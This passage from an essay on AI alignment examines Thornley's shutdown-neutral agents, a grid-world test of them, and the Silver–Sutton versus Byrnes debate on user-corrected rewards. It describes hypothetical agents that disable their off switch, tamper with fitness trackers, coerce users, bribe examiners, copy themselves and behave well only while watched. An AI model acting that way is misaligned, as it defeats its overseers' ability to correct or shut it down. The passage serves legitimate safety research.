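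In 2025, readers challenged Byrnes's view in online discussions. Among other things, they disputed his earlier claim that Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to care only about distant future states, arguing that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover whole trajectories. Byrnes dropped the claim, but still suspected that Yudkowsky hadn't fully worked out what utility functions over trajectories imply for the dangers of AI.

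The critics also argued that showing such preferences are possible isn't enough, because someone still has to write down the utility function with all its trade-offs. That function may be so complex that training is unlikely to produce it. They added that an agent can't safely switch between two utility functions depending on the situation, because while acting on one, it would have a reason to rewrite itself so that it never used the other. Byrnes replied that a single utility function can include any trade-off, but agreed that he had no concrete specification and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

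This objection seems fair. History-based preferences make it possible to express a goal such as "humans remain in control", and Byrnes's proposal shows why that matters. But the agent would have to learn the concept of control, so the designer could still specify that concept wrongly, or the agent could learn a different one.

### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a more concrete proposal for the narrower problem of building an agent that never resists being switched off. He thinks it is hard to teach an agent directly not to resist, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work isn't.

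Thornley would instead train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good hour to a bad hour and a good day to a bad day, but has no preference between any hour and any day. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose a guard completes four rounds an hour, and its owner is equally likely to switch it off after one hour or two. Disabling the switch would take the guard as long as one round and raise the chance of a second hour from 50 to 90 per cent.

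| | Rounds if it runs for one hour | Rounds if it runs for two hours | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Disable the switch | 3 | 7 | 6.6 |

An ordinary maximiser disables its off switch. Thornley's agent compares one-hour runs only with other one-hour runs, and two-hour runs only with other two-hour runs. It loses a round in both cases if it disables the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. This works even if the agent's goal is bad. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips would still let people switch it off.

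To train this lack of preference, the designer gives the agent repeated choices between lengths and lowers its reward when it chooses a length it has chosen before. The agent must not be able to see or remember its earlier choices. In a simplified version, an agent has two runs and can make each short or long. It earns 1 for doing as well as possible in a run of the chosen length, but only ½ in the second run if it repeats the length of the first. If it chooses "long" with probability p each time, it repeats itself with probability p² + (1 − p)², and its expected total is

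1 + 1 − ½[p² + (1 − p)²] = 1.5 + p(1 − p)

This is 1.5 if the agent always chooses the same length and reaches its maximum of 1.75 at p = ½, so its best strategy is to toss a fair coin.

As with the coin flip in the corridor, no Markov reward can make this coin toss strictly optimal. A Markov reward makes the expected total a linear function of p, so p = ½ can at best tie with other values of p. The penalty for repetition depends on two choices at once, so it makes the expected total a curve instead.

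An agent that remembered its first choice could pick the other length the second time and earn the full 2 without any randomness. Adding the earlier choice to the state would therefore defeat the purpose. The designer has to keep the reward's memory from this agent, whereas the corridor robot needs access to its reward's memory to do its task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents with such a reward in grid worlds. They measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and usefulness, or how well the agent pursues its goal. The agents learned to be nearly optimal on both. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

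*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that performance here is measured relative to the length of the run. A guard that completes all four possible rounds in one hour therefore counts as fully useful, as does one that completes all eight in two hours. A guard that chooses between one and two hours with equal probability averages six rounds, while one that always works for two hours completes eight. The measure is reasonable if the owner decides when to stop, but it hides the lost rounds if the agent sometimes stops by its own choice.

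### Objections to the shutdown proposal

Thornley's agents violate completeness, one of the four conditions behind expected utility, because they can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a four-round hour and an eight-round pair of hours would prefer whichever was slightly improved. Thornley's agent has no preference between them however much either improves. He compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

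Critics can respond with a version of the pizza example. The guard swaps a two-hour run with eight rounds for a one-hour run with four, then swaps that for a two-hour run with seven. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with one round fewer and nothing in return. A capable agent might notice this and complete its preferences, which could again give it a reason to resist shutdown.

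Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. It could refuse, for example, to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes the agent's choice depend on the past. But a policy with memory can follow such a plan, and a designer who wants the agent to allow shutdown may not mind the objection. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the broader claim that agents must either act like expected utility maximisers or waste resources.

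If the guard could disable the switch without giving anything up, it would have no preference either way and might do so at random. Thornley's argument therefore works best when resistance requires some sacrifice, which it usually does. Grid-world tests also show only what an agent does when it chooses between lengths directly. Like the robot that followed the lamp, a more capable agent might learn to vary its choices in training without becoming neutral about being switched off elsewhere. Thornley argues that simple conditions are easier to instil than complicated human values, which is plausible, but tests this small can't confirm it for very capable agents.

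### A reward that the user keeps correcting

Other researchers see less need for special constraints because they expect people to correct the reward as the agent learns. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the most capable agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues against training agents on people's ratings of actions before the consequences are known, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies its rater doesn't appreciate. The paper favors grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For example, the person who eats a cake reports whether it tasted good, instead of an expert judging the recipe. A security company could similarly reward a guard robot for preventing break-ins, and let it discover a better patrol than anyone had thought of.

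A single signal of this kind wouldn't let users choose their own goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and the network uses her reports to adjust the combination. The system thus optimises the user's feedback at the upper level and the grounded signals at the lower level.

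Silver and Sutton argue that letting human feedback change an agent's reward makes mistakes correctable. If an agent starts to make far too many paperclips, people show concern and the reward changes before the damage is serious. People likewise revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

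Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such agents are coming but thinks their reward would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent can force her to report that she is satisfied. An agent with five years to improve her Spanish exam results could acquire money and make copies of itself in case they prove useful, or it could bribe the examiner.

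Byrnes doesn't think the upper level helps. On his reading of the proposal, which he admits may be wrong, the user's feedback sets the weights on perhaps a hundred signals. If every combination rewards dangerous behaviour, choosing skilfully between them is no use, and he calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". A shorter time horizon would reduce the danger but also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes contrasts their hopes with MONA, whose designers want to avoid strategies that people don't understand.

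Byrnes accepts that correcting an agent by trial and error works today and will keep working for some time. The designer trains the agent, watches it, switches it off if it misbehaves and changes the reward. Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. Such an agent could behave well while people are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't switch it off.

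There is no dispute that a reward can express a goal such as patrolling, since a network that takes in all of an agent's interactions can reward a patrol and can learn the necessary memory from data. Silver and Sutton rely on people to find and fix the other mistakes in time. But a user who can adjust the reward as she goes also makes the learning process what Armstrong and colleagues call riggable, so the agent may gain by influencing her.

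Gradual correction is sensible for a guard robot whose owner can watch it and reach the switch. But Silver and Sutton's reply assumes that people will still be able to change the reward when an agent is capable enough to prevent correction, which Byrnes disputes. He hasn't proved that every reward of this kind would fail, and he believes a safe one probably exists. But he asks anyone who thinks they have one to write it down so that others can look for flaws, and Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch.
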